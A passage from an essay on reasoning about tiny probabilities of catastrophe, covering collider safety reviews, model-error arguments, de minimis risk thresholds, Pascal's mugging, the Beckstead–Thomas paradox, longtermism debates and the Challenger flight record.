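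Soon after the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely", as Time reported, but by the 1970s he was writing that there had been "no chance whatever". Both descriptions can be reasonable. If the physicists' argument was right, the air couldn't burn, but anyone relying on it in July 1945 had to allow for an oversight. The Castle Bravo designers overlooked an important reaction less than nine years later. However, the physicists in 1945 had exaggerated the danger so heavily that only a large error in the dangerous direction would have mattered.

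A tiny calculated probability can be weak evidence on its own. In *P4 2 Atmospheric Ignition*, a paper in an undergraduate physics journal, Fotedar, Owusu Boamah and McCrea (2024) estimate the chance that the first nuclear test would have started a chain reaction in the air. The abstract on the journal's website gives about $8.5 \times 10^{-50}$, but the paper itself gives about $1.3 \times 10^{-19}$, which is more than $10^{30}$ times higher. Both numbers look negligible, but at least one must be wrong, and that should reduce a reader's trust in either.

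### The collider safety reviews

Before the RHIC particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, physicists reviewed three ways it might destroy the Earth. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* lists them: a black hole that swallows ordinary matter, a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, and a "strangelet". A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter, containing particles called strange quarks, that might convert whatever it touched into more of itself. The reviewers saw no reason to delay the opening. Another group, led by Arnon Dar, used the observed rate of exploding stars to argue that the risk from strangelets was below two in a billion per year.

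Kent objected to the way both groups presented such figures. They were upper bounds, and the true risk could well be zero, but anyone who relies on a bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. Over RHIC's planned ten years, Dar's bound allows a risk of $2 \times 10^{-8}$, which is an expected loss of 120 lives in a population of six billion. Kent doubted that anyone would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. Dar's group had also written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but over that period their bound adds up to 1, so it places no limit on the risk. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that bounds as weak as about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew the remark after Kent criticized it, and said that they relied on theoretical arguments instead.

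Dar's bound took about 30 steps to derive. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is vastly higher than the risk the argument was supposed to establish. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a real flaw in the safety case. The reviews had given too much weight to the Earth's survival, since nobody would be around to observe the alternative. Their own analysis, which allowed for this, put the risk below one in a trillion per year, lower than Dar's bound.

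CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, commissioned a new review before it started the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) relied heavily on cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. When a cosmic-ray proton with an energy of $10^{17}$ electronvolts hits a stationary proton, it makes as much energy available as two protons colliding in the LHC. About $5 \times 10^{-14}$ such particles strike each square centimeter of the Earth per second. Over the Earth's whole surface and its 4.5 billion years, that comes to more than $3 \times 10^{22}$ collisions. The LHC's two main detectors expected about $10^{17}$ collisions each, so cosmic rays have already repeated the LHC's whole program on Earth about a hundred thousand times. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so they have repeated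 it about a billion times there. For all the stars in the visible universe, the total is about $10^{31}$.

This doesn't settle the matter for black holes. Anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving very fast and might pass through the Earth, while something created in the LHC could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues discuss this difference at length. An electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, however fast it began, and both still exist. A neutral one might escape from them, but not from a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are far denser. Black holes that grew quickly would have destroyed such stars long before the ages at which astronomers observe them, and if the growth were slow, the Earth would last for billions of years anyway.

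Critics thought the review claimed too much. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis, complains that CERN's 2003 report relied on black holes evaporating, and that the 2008 review switched to cosmic rays without explaining why, then declared "no conceivable danger". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) adds that the physicists never published a probability, although Michelangelo Mangano, one of the reviewers, mentioned odds below $10^{-40}$ in a talk. The complaint about language is justified, because nobody can be sure enough that a long physics argument is right to call danger inconceivable or to use $10^{-40}$ as their credence in disaster. The 2008 review still defends evaporation and adds the stars as a safeguard in case it doesn't happen, so the switch is less damaging than it sounds. Ellis and colleagues also acknowledge that no experiment had directly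 detected the radiation by which black holes should evaporate.

### What would happen if the safety argument failed

Ord and colleagues ask how good the LHC's safety case had to be. Suppose society would accept an expected loss of up to 1,000 lives. With 6.5 billion people alive, the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed, $P(X \mid \neg A) \times P(\neg A)$, must then be no more than about $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$. If the argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume the chance was that low without a substantial argument.

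Randall, a commenter on Bruce Schneier's post *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), wrote that a flawed safety argument doesn't make a disaster likely. If he publishes a paper to prove that a pink unicorn won't impale him, and one paper in 10,000 is wrong, that doesn't give him a one-in-10,000 chance of being impaled. He is right, and the formula already allows for this, since $P(X \mid \neg A)$ can be as small as the evidence warrants. We can estimate it from everything else we know, leaving out the flawed argument.

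Several obstacles would still remain before the LHC could cause a catastrophe. The collider can't make black holes under Einstein's theory as it stands, so space would need extra dimensions of a suitable kind. The black holes would also have to survive, lose their charge and grow quickly, and white dwarfs would somehow have to withstand them. An arithmetic error about white dwarfs would leave the other obstacles in place. A chance well below 0.15% therefore seems defensible, unless a single deep error in physics could remove several obstacles at once.

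Another commenter, Rob Adams, jokingly used the formula to argue for an absurd risk. He proposed that dropping a pencil fast enough would turn all matter into pencil. He gave the physicists a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, and his theory a 10% chance of being true if they were. That makes a one-in-100,000 chance of killing six billion people, or 60,000 expected deaths, though he put the figure in the millions. The 10% is a mistake because, even if the physicists were wrong, there would be no reason to favor his story over countless others just as silly, and they can't all have a 10% chance. Ord and colleagues reply that since nobody knows of any way for a pencil to destroy the world, refusing to drop it is just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel.

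Some people extend this reply to the LHC itself. Randall suggested that failing to run it could cause human extinction, because its discoveries might lead to a technology that people will need to survive. If nobody can tell whether that chance is larger or smaller than the chance of disaster, perhaps neither should affect the decision. Kent partly agrees, writing that the chance of a hugely beneficial discovery might be small but needn't be small compared with $10^{-15}$.

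Two speculative chances, however small, cancel only if they are about equal. If a machine had a one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people and a one-in-twenty-million chance of saving them, the difference would still be 400 expected deaths. Spending a year checking a safety case usually delays the benefits by only a year, whereas the destruction of the Earth would be permanent. The cancelling argument works well for pencils, where more study would be pointless, but it is much weaker where an investigation could show which chance is larger. Kent adds that benefits can justify taking a risk but can't make it negligible.

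Several of Schneier's commenters also complained that the inputs to the formula are guesses. They are, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that imprecise and disputed probabilities are unavoidable in managing risk, since doing nothing is also a choice. Ord and colleagues apply the same doubt to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take the report's one in a billion at face value. The overall figure is then

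$$(0.9 \times 10^{-9}) + (0.1 \times 10^{-6}) \approx 10^{-7},$$

which is still a hundred times what the report stated.

### Independent arguments and observed data

A second safety argument helps most if the flaws that would ruin the first would not ruin it too. Suppose each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is one in a million. If disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance when both fail, model error adds only one in a billion to the risk of disaster. But if half the flaws that would ruin one argument would also ruin the other, the chance that both fail is one in 2,000, and model error adds one in two million. Kent warns that the arguments about RHIC overlapped in this way, because physicists needed theory to interpret the evidence from the Moon and stars.

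Overlap can occasionally make things safer. A dangerous black hole would have to be both long-lived and neutral. Ellis and colleagues explain that black holes lose their charge through much the same physics that makes them evaporate. If that physics is wrong, black holes may last, but they will probably also stay charged. Charged black holes would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, and the survival of both would be good evidence that such black holes are harmless.

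Measurements can replace some of the assumptions in a safety argument. The case against strangelets had assumed that collisions between iron nuclei, which cosmic rays cause on the Moon, were much like collisions between heavier nuclei in the laboratory. RHIC later collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and one simple model fitted the particles from both copper and gold collisions. The model treats each collision as a furnace, at about 1.6 trillion degrees for gold. A strangelet should melt at a far lower temperature, so Ellis and colleagues compare making one to making an ice cube in a furnace.

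People can also look for mistakes by following the recommendations of Ord and colleagues, who suggest that separate groups repeat the calculations and that a "red team" try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" assesses it objectively. Four of the five physicists who wrote the 2008 review worked at CERN, which had built the machine. That doesn't make their physics wrong, but Kent had argued five years earlier that such reviews should involve experts with no stake in the experiment.

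Ellis and colleagues planned to test the furnace model again at the LHC, where a thousand collisions between heavy nuclei would be enough for a first check. If the model was mistaken, physicists could then correct it before the later runs, but they had to go ahead with the first thousand collisions based on the data from RHIC.

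## How small a chance may be ignored

Some chance of disaster remains however often people check a safety argument, and nobody has time to weigh every such chance before acting. A cook who drives to the shops for a missing ingredient doesn't usually consider that she might kill someone on the way. According to the de minimis principle, people may leave a risk out of a decision if it is small enough, so she doesn't have to consider it. The name comes from a legal maxim, *de minimis non curat lex*, meaning that the law doesn't concern itself with trifles.

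Ignoring a risk is different from accepting it. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, point out that a patient may accept a high risk of side effects because a medicine will do him a lot of good. He has weighed the risk, whereas someone who applies the de minimis principle leaves the risk out before weighing anything.

### Thresholds in regulation

Regulators have set numerical cutoffs for risks small enough to ignore, and *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) describes several that were in use at the time. The Environmental Protection Agency, the Food and Drug Administration and other American agencies often used a cutoff of one in a million for a person's lifetime risk of cancer. For natural hazards, planners used the 100-year flood or the 475-year earthquake. Water has a 1% chance of reaching the level of a 100-year flood in any given year, so such floods don't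 necessarily come once a century. A 475-year earthquake has a one-in-475 chance each year, or about 10% over 50 years.

These cutoffs are very far apart. A town that prepares only for the 100-year flood ignores worse floods, which together have a chance of up to 1% a year. That is ten thousand times the cancer cutoff, even though the cancer cutoff covers a whole lifetime rather than a single year. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because most people survive a flood, but the floods the town ignores would do the most damage.

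Adler thinks that only policymakers' limited time, knowledge and reasoning power (their "bounded rationality") could justify ignoring risks below some cutoff. He finds it plausible that some cutoffs help policymakers, but says it isn't clear which ones do, or even how to find out.

Suppose that a food additive gives every person in a country of 340 million, about the population of the United States, a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of dying from cancer. The risk is tiny for each of them, but the expected loss is

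$$340{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 340 \text{ lives},$$

or about four a year if people live for 80 years. It may still be right to leave the additive alone. If a replacement costs $10 billion, and the government can save a life on the roads for $1 million, the same money would save 10,000 people there. But if a replacement costs $1 million, refusing to buy it would be absurd. A regulator who ignores every risk of one in a million or less will ignore this one in both cases.

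A low enough cutoff does much less harm. The Food and Drug Administration once described the cancer risk from the dye D&C Orange No. 17, estimated at one in 19 billion, as de minimis. If 340 million people faced that risk, the expected loss would be about 0.02 lives, and by the same reckoning removing it would be worth at most about $18,000. Hardly any regulation costs that little, so a regulator would seldom go wrong by ignoring a risk this small.

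### Where to put the threshold

Lundgren and Stefánsson begin with the philosopher Martin Peterson, who asked why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of one in a million but not a risk of 1.00001 in a million. Any exact cutoff seems arbitrary, so some people have looked for a more principled test.

One proposal is to ignore a harm if scientists could never establish afterwards whether it had happened, but such harms can kill as many people as detectable ones. Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of three substances that each raise the chance of death by half a percentage point, and so kill five people in every thousand exposed. The first causes a disease that nobody would otherwise get, so doctors can identify all five victims. The second raises the number of deaths from 10 to 15, so statisticians can tell that it killed people but not which ones. The third raises the number from 100 to 105,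 an increase that can't be distinguished from normal variation. Under the proposal, only the third substance would be treated as harmless.

Another proposal is to ignore an artificial risk that is no greater than the natural risk of the same kind. But nature isn't always safe. Radon, for example, is a natural radioactive gas that damages people's health.

Peterson thinks the threshold is vague. He thinks some risks, such as a lifetime risk of one in a trillion, are still clearly small enough to ignore, just as some people are clearly tall even though "tall" is vague. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether even such a small risk can be ignored depends on how many people bear it. In an imaginary world of $10^{20}$ people, a one-in-a-trillion risk to each would kill about 100 million of them, whereas in a village of 100 people, a risk of one in 10,000 to each would probably kill nobody.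 So the threshold has to depend on the context, and somebody has to decide which context to use.

Suppose the 340 million people who eat the additive live in 34,000 towns of 10,000 people each, and each town council decides for itself whether to ban it. Each council calculates that the additive has about a 1% chance of ever killing anybody in its town. If every council treats that chance as negligible and permits the additive, about 340 people die.

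Lundgren and Stefánsson present this as a dilemma. If people apply the principle locally, it lets them ignore deaths that are practically certain, although it was meant to let them ignore only what won't make a difference. If they apply it to the whole population, a regulator has to consider everyone the additive will ever reach, along with the other chemicals companies will introduce. No real regulator can do that, yet the limits of real regulators were supposed to be the reason for having a threshold.

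Weighing expected losses is often easier than applying a threshold. If additives don't interact, each one's expected loss is the same however many others there are, so the regulator can simply compare it with the losses a ban would cause. With a threshold, she also has to know about the others. If she ignores a thousand additives that each carry a one-in-a-million risk, each person's total risk is about one in a thousand, and the expected loss is about 340,000 lives. The hundred farm chemicals raised the same problem, but here the regulator hasn't weighed the additives' benefits.

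The dilemma is less damaging to a rule of thumb. An official with a thousand risks to review can sensibly start with the largest expected losses and never reach the smallest. But she has to count the people exposed to each risk before she can rank them.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to versions of the principle that let people ignore small risks completely. In their example, a risk analyst has to rank two playground paints purely by their effects on health. The paints are identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If she ignores that risk, she must rank the paints as equally good. But the harmless paint is at least as good in every situation, and better if a child with the condition comes to play. Decision theorists call this statewise dominance, and few would defend a rule that treats the two paints as equal.

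### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, argues that ignoring small risks can be rational even for people with unlimited time, but he agrees that a probability threshold is the wrong way to do it. His first reason is that the result depends on how you describe the danger. Suppose you want to drill into a wall, and one house in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls, half of it blue and half brown. You may ignore any outcome with a chance below one in 15,000. If you list "asbestos" as a single outcome, you have to consider it before you drill. If you list blue and brown asbestos separately, each has a chance of one in 20,000, so you may ignore both. You could even describe the dust so precisely that every possible result of drilling fell below the threshold and could be ignored.

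Smith also objects that a probability threshold permits what he calls a death lottery. Someone puts one marked ticket in a barrel with many blank ones, draws a ticket, and kills an innocent person if it is marked. With enough blank tickets, the chance of a death falls below any threshold, and below the chance of killing somebody on a drive to the pharmacy. Smith would drive to the pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend's headache, but he wouldn't run the lottery to get them, however many blank tickets it had.

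His solution is to use two measures of risk for two different jobs. Normic risk, which depends on how much special explanation an event would need, determines what people may ignore. Probability determines how much weight to give to whatever is left. Each possible state of the world gets a rank for abnormality, starting at 0 for the most normal, and you choose a highest rank that you will consider. Let $N$ be the claim that nothing above that rank happens. The value of an action $A$ is then

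$$\sum_{S} P(S \mid N)\, u(A, S),$$

where $u(A, S)$ is the utility of doing $A$ if the state of the world is $S$. This is ordinary expected utility, calculated as though nothing too abnormal could happen.

Smith may leave a death on the drive to the pharmacy out of the calculation, because it would require the brakes to fail or the driver to faint. The death lottery must always be included, because drawing the marked ticket needs no more explanation than drawing any other. Dividing asbestos by color doesn't remove it from the calculation either. "Blue or brown asbestos" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two colors, so if you have to consider asbestos, you have to consider at least one of them.

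Smith mentions a problem he doesn't solve. After an earthquake, 20 supports are holding up a roof, and it will collapse if any one fails. Builders have checked each support carefully, so a failure would call for a special explanation. The failure of at least one support is no more normal than the failure of a particular one, so the theory may let you ignore a collapse when you decide whether to move in. But if each support has an independent 2% chance of failing, the roof has about a 33% chance of collapsing. Smith replies that a probability threshold does no better, because you could list each support's failure as a separate outcome. That is true, but someone who added up the expected losses would stay out of the building.

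Lundgren and Stefánsson later made three objections to the normic theory, and Smith replied in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Their first is that the playground problem returns if the children's condition is abnormal as well as rare. Smith suggests using full expected utility to break ties, which gives the right answer for two paints that are otherwise identical. But if the safe paint costs one cent more, there is no tie to break, and the theory favors the dangerous paint.

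The next objection concerns diseases such as hypothyroidism, which are abnormal by definition but cheap to treat, so it would be foolish to ignore them. Smith has a good reply: abnormality depends on the evidence, and once a patient has symptoms, his being healthy would need explaining too. Early Lyme disease may have no symptoms, but someone planning a trip abroad who has no rash and knows of no tick bite seems entitled to ignore the possibility that she has it.

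Their third objection is that the worst dangers may also be the most abnormal. Very high levels of radon in building materials are rarer than moderate levels and much more harmful, so under the theory we might ignore the cases that matter most. According to Smith, knowing that radon levels are usually low doesn't make a high level abnormal in his sense. It would become abnormal if someone had tested the materials thoroughly and found nothing. This reply is weaker, because a mistaken all-clear needs an explanation whether the test misses one dangerous sample in ten or one in a million, and a family choosing a house needs to know which rate applies.

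Smith accepts that his theory sometimes lets people ignore extremely severe outcomes, and he thinks it should. Suppose you are choosing between two grocery shops. The road to one passes some diplomatic buildings, so driving there makes it slightly more likely that you will crash into an envoy, ruin a negotiation and start a nuclear war. Surely you may still choose by distance and price. But we can explain this without the theory of normic risk. If the extra chance of killing all eight billion people were one in $10^{18}$, then at $1 million a life, avoiding it would be worth less than a cent. It makes sense to ignore that even if you think every risk counts. However, this explanation works only if the possible loss has some limit, and in several famous arguments it has none.

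### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

In the 17th century, the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they think it unlikely that he exists. If God exists, a believer gains an eternity of happiness. If he doesn't, the believer has lost only some time and some pleasures. Let $p$ be the probability that God exists and $c$ the finite cost of believing. The expected value of belief is

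$$(p \times \infty) - c = \infty$$

for any $p$ above zero. Pascal's wager is like the argument from no guarantee in reverse. There, any doubt about a disaster was enough to dismiss it, while here any possibility of heaven is enough to decide the matter. Neither argument depends on how large the probability is.

The usual objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods. One might reward only members of a different religion, and another might punish people for believing. If these possibilities also have some probability, both belief and disbelief carry a chance of infinite happiness and of infinite misery, so multiplying each outcome's probability by its value no longer gives a reason to prefer either.

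Pascal's mugging is a similar problem without infinite payoffs. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, a man in a dark alley offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in return for his wallet. Smith prefers a version in which a stranger threatens to order a nuclear strike that will kill billions of people unless you give him your wallet. You don't believe him, but you can't rule it out. If the strike would kill all eight billion people and you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, keeping your wallet has an expected loss of eight lives. You could lower the probability to one in a trillion, but then he could point out that the strike would also prevent trillions of future people from being born.

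Almost everyone would keep the wallet. One justification is that larger threats are less believable. If a threat to kill ten times as many people is only a twentieth as likely to be true, each tenfold increase halves the expected loss, and the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating. This seems right for muggers, but the probability may not fall that fast in every case. Another justification is that there is no obvious reason why a man who would start a nuclear war over a wallet would be less dangerous once he had it. If you can't tell whether handing it over makes war more or less likely, the two chances cancel, as they did for the falling pencil.

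### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

These replies depend on doubting the stranger. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a harder problem, in which the probabilities are given. You are on your deathbed, holding a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to replace it with a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower. He keeps making offers, each time multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by another 0.1%.

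| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 1,000 | $10^{1{,}000}$ | about 0.37 |
| 50,000 | $10^{50{,}000}$ | less than 1 in $10^{21}$ |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to value such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

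- A reckless theory values long shots too highly. For any certain benefit, however good, and any chance above zero, however tiny, there is some finite prize so large that the tiny chance of it is better.
- A timid theory values small differences in probability too highly. In some cases it rejects a slight drop in the chance of a prize, however much larger the prize becomes in return.
- A non-transitive theory allows A to be better than B, and B to be better than C, without A being better than C.

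The proof is short:

1. Start with any benefit that you are certain to get.
2. If your theory isn't timid, some larger benefit would make up for a slight cut in its probability. So there is a better gamble with a slightly lower chance of success.
3. The same is true of that gamble, and of the next. A finite number of slight cuts can bring the probability down to any figure above zero.
4. Each gamble is better than the one before. If your theory is transitive, the last is therefore better than the first.
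5. The first was a certainty and the last is a tiny chance, so your theory is reckless.

The proof doesn't require anyone to maximize expected utility. Buchak's formula for cautious people gives a tiny chance of a prize less weight than expected utility does, but it still gives it some weight. A tiny chance of a large enough prize will therefore outweigh a certain benefit, unless there is a limit to how good an outcome can be.

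Some people might happily be timid about their own lives, since ten thousand years may be enough for anyone. But Francis's *Summary* points out that timidity is much harder to defend when the tickets save other people. If each new ticket saves ten times as many lives with almost the same probability, refusing one seems plainly wrong.

Beckstead and Thomas add that timid theories also have trouble when the chance of success is low to begin with. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer offers to alter it so that it has a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 people and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. That is surely an improvement. With the same chances, a second alteration would let it save 100,000 people or 998, and so on. After 1,000 alterations, it has a 9.9% chance of saving $10^{1{,}003}$ people, and otherwise saves nobody. On a timid theory, the final machine may be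 no better than the original. If so, at least one of the alterations must not be an improvement, although each gives a 9.9% chance of saving ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer.

The simplest way to be timid is to put a ceiling on how good the world can be. But then whether helping people on Earth is worthwhile could depend on how many happy people live in a distant galaxy that nobody can reach. If enough live there, the world is already close to the ceiling, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would make hardly any difference.

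De minimis thresholds are another way to be timid. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that people treat very small probabilities as zero. Beckstead and Thomas revise this idea to avoid the problem that Smith illustrates with blue and brown asbestos. In their version, you ignore the best and worst outcomes as groups, up to some total probability, rather than ignoring each unlikely outcome separately. The ignored outcomes matter only for breaking ties. But if the threshold is one in 100,000, a chance just above it of saving one person counts as better than a chance just below it of saving $10^{80}$ people. Someone who follows this rule would also still give up any certain benefit for a 1.1-in-100,000 chance of a large enough prize.

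Reckless theories have their own problems. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some enormously long life is better than a certain century of life, a one-in-a-trillion chance of living forever must be at least as good. A reckless person should therefore prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward that is certain, as in Pascal's wager.

She also has trouble with the St. Petersburg gamble, which has puzzled mathematicians for centuries. It offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Its expected value is

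$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2\right) + \left(\tfrac{1}{4} \times 4\right) + \left(\tfrac{1}{8} \times 8\right) + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots = \infty.$$

The gamble is therefore worth more than anything it can pay. Whatever she won, she would want to hand it back and play again.

That leaves non-transitivity, which Beckstead and Thomas mostly set aside. Someone who preferred each of the devil's tickets to the one before, but preferred the first to the last, would be vulnerable to a money pump like the one Yudkowsky faced.

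The paradox also arises for disasters. A person who is reckless about bad outcomes would accept a certain, terrible loss to avoid even a tiny chance of a large enough one. A timid person would sometimes refuse to make a disaster vastly smaller if doing so made it even slightly more likely. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity especially implausible here, because the thousandth year of suffering seems as bad as the first.

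None of the options is attractive, but the paradox arises only if the stakes can grow without limit. If we count only people now alive, no disaster can kill more than about eight billion. A one-in-$10^{20}$ chance of that is an expected loss of less than a billionth of one life. So someone who counts only living people can multiply probability by deaths in the ordinary way, and tiny chances will carry almost no weight. The problem arises when the stakes include an astronomical number of future people, or an infinite reward.

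### Where ordinary small risks end

Lewis argues in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* that it is a mistake to call any unlikely disaster a "Pascal's mugging", as people sometimes do, because people regularly take precautions against one-in-a-million chances and aren't thought foolish for it. Jet engines fail only about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and airliners can fly on one engine, but pilots still practice engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each takeoff. The latest fatal crashes from engine failure that Lewis could find happened in the 1990s, and he puts the risk of such a crash at less than one in a million flights.

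His other examples include voting and asteroids. In an election with 20 million voters, early research implied that one vote had at most about a one-in-two-million chance of deciding the result. Yet many people think voting is worthwhile for the sake of everyone the result affects. Astronomers look for asteroids large enough to devastate the planet, although the chance that one will hit in a given century is between about one in a million and one in ten million.

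Precautions against asteroids are better evidence than precautions against airliner crashes, because nobody expects to see an asteroid strike. There are millions of flights a year, so a danger that destroyed one flight in a million would cause several crashes a year, and an airline that guarded against it would be preparing for something it could expect to see. Lewis allows that people might be spending too much on asteroid precautions. If they are, it is because the costs are too high for the expected benefits, and anyone who thinks so needs to show it with numbers, not just call the precautions Pascalian.

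Lewis doesn't claim to know exactly where Pascalian chances begin. He thinks that one in ten billion is reasonably Pascalian and one in a hundred definitely isn't, and he defends ordinary reasoning only down to about one in a million. A 10% risk, like the one that alarmed Rabi, is far too large to be Pascalian. Some people who work on AI think there is at least a 10% chance that it will cause human extinction. Their estimate may be wrong, but they are right to take a 10% risk seriously.

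The critics may be thinking of one person's chance of preventing a disaster, which can be tiny even when the disaster is fairly likely. Suppose that a donation lowers the risk of human extinction by one in ten billion. The donation saves 0.8 lives in expectation, even though the chance sounds Pascalian, and 10,000 such donations would lower the risk by one in a million. If every donor refuses because his own contribution is too small, they all make the town councils' mistake. Lewis therefore suggests asking whether the chance reaches one in a million under at least one reasonable way of grouping the efforts.

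### Probabilities without arguments

The critics may instead mean that the stakes are doubtful. Longtermists often say that preventing extinction matters far more than anything else because of the vast number of people who could live later. Many of the largest estimates of its value depend on the assumption that we live in a "time of perils", in which the risk of extinction is high now but will soon become very low and stay there. Without that assumption, surviving this century is worth much less. If the risk stayed at 20% a century, for example, humanity would last only about five centuries on average.

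David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written several papers against longtermism, argues that nobody has given enough evidence for a time of perils. He complains that longtermists respond by assigning it a "nontrivial" probability, such as 1%, without adding evidence. A 1% chance of a future with $10^{30}$ people gives an expected $10^{28}$ people, so the longtermist seems to win the argument whatever the critic says.

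Thorstad answers that anyone can name hypotheses with enormous stakes. One is that everyone in the future will spend their lives tied up and listening to Christmas carols, and he would give that a probability below $10^{-100}$, not 1%. Countless stories about the distant future are incompatible with each other, so most of them must have tiny probabilities. The versions of the time of perils that support the largest numbers also combine four claims: the risk is 10–20% this century, it drops within a few centuries, it drops by a factor of 10,000 or more, and it stays low for perhaps a million years. If each claim had a 10% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be one in 10,000. Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that the true figure is anywhere near that high.

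Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher whom Thorstad criticizes, replies that his 1% was only an illustration. He was objecting to a paper in which Thorstad called the time of perils "probably false" and drew conclusions about the value of preventing extinction. Suppose you are 99% confident in a theory on which some precaution is worth 1 unit, and give a 1% chance to one on which it is worth a million. The precaution is worth about 10,000 units in expectation, so showing that the second theory is probably false isn't enough to show that the precaution has little value. Chappell also denies that skeptics are entitled to assume the probability is negligible until somebody proves otherwise. Another defender adds that a time of perils is much more plausible than centuries of compulsory carols, because people generally want to survive and will try to make the world safer.

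Chappell is right about the arithmetic. "Probably false" is no better a reason to ignore a large stake than "not guaranteed" is to ignore a disaster. But Thorstad is right that we can't get the 1% from the arithmetic, just as we couldn't get the 10% in the pencil joke from it.

Very small probability estimates need support too. Someone who gives the time of perils hypothesis a probability of one in $10^{15}$ is claiming to know a great deal about the next million years, and should be less sure because their argument may contain a mistake.

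## What a run of good luck shows

People often argue that a disaster is unlikely because the machine has run for years without one. That record is better evidence than the mere fact that disaster isn't guaranteed. If a plane has landed safely a thousand times, you can be practically certain that it doesn't crash on every second flight. But a record of modest length can't rule out a modest risk, and people tend to treat it as stronger evidence of safety than it is.

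### Twenty-four safe flights

On January 28, 1986, the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. It was the shuttle's 25th flight, and the first 24 crews had all returned safely. What should someone who knew only about those 24 flights have concluded about the risk of the next one?

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out an answer to questions of this kind in the 18th century. Let $p$ be the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight, and assume that it is the same for every flight and that flights don't affect one another. Suppose you start with no idea what $p$ is, so you treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of $n$ safe flights in a row is $(1-p)^n$. By Bayes' theorem, your credence after those flights should be spread over the values of $p$ in proportion to $(1-p)^n$. Multiplying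 by $n+1$ makes the total equal 1, so the average value of $p$ is

$$\int_0^1 p\,(n+1)(1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

This is the rule of succession for a record without failures. After 24 safe flights, it gives a chance of 1 in 26, or about 4%, that the next flight will be lost.

Statisticians also ask how high the chance could have been without making the record surprising. To find the 95% upper bound, they look for the value of $p$ at which $n$ safe flights in a row would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

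$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

The bound is just under 12% for 24 flights and close to $3/n$ for longer records. A shuttle that killed its crew on one flight in ten could quite easily have produced the record NASA had in January 1986. NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights in a row, or more than 800 years of daily launches, to bring the bound down to one in 100,000.

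Laplace's rule has a weak starting assumption. Before the first flight, when $n$ is 0, it gives a 50% chance of disaster, a risk no astronaut would have accepted. Laplace himself applied the rule to the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow, then added that anyone who understood the solar system should be far more confident than the rule implies. Engineers also knew a good deal about rockets before the shuttle flew, so they could have made a better estimate than 4%, though not a much better one from the 24 flights alone.

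### Engineers, managers and Russian roulette

Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures and managers the low ones. At the managers' figure, he pointed out, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

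The range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design and that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no people, and that with a crew aboard the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

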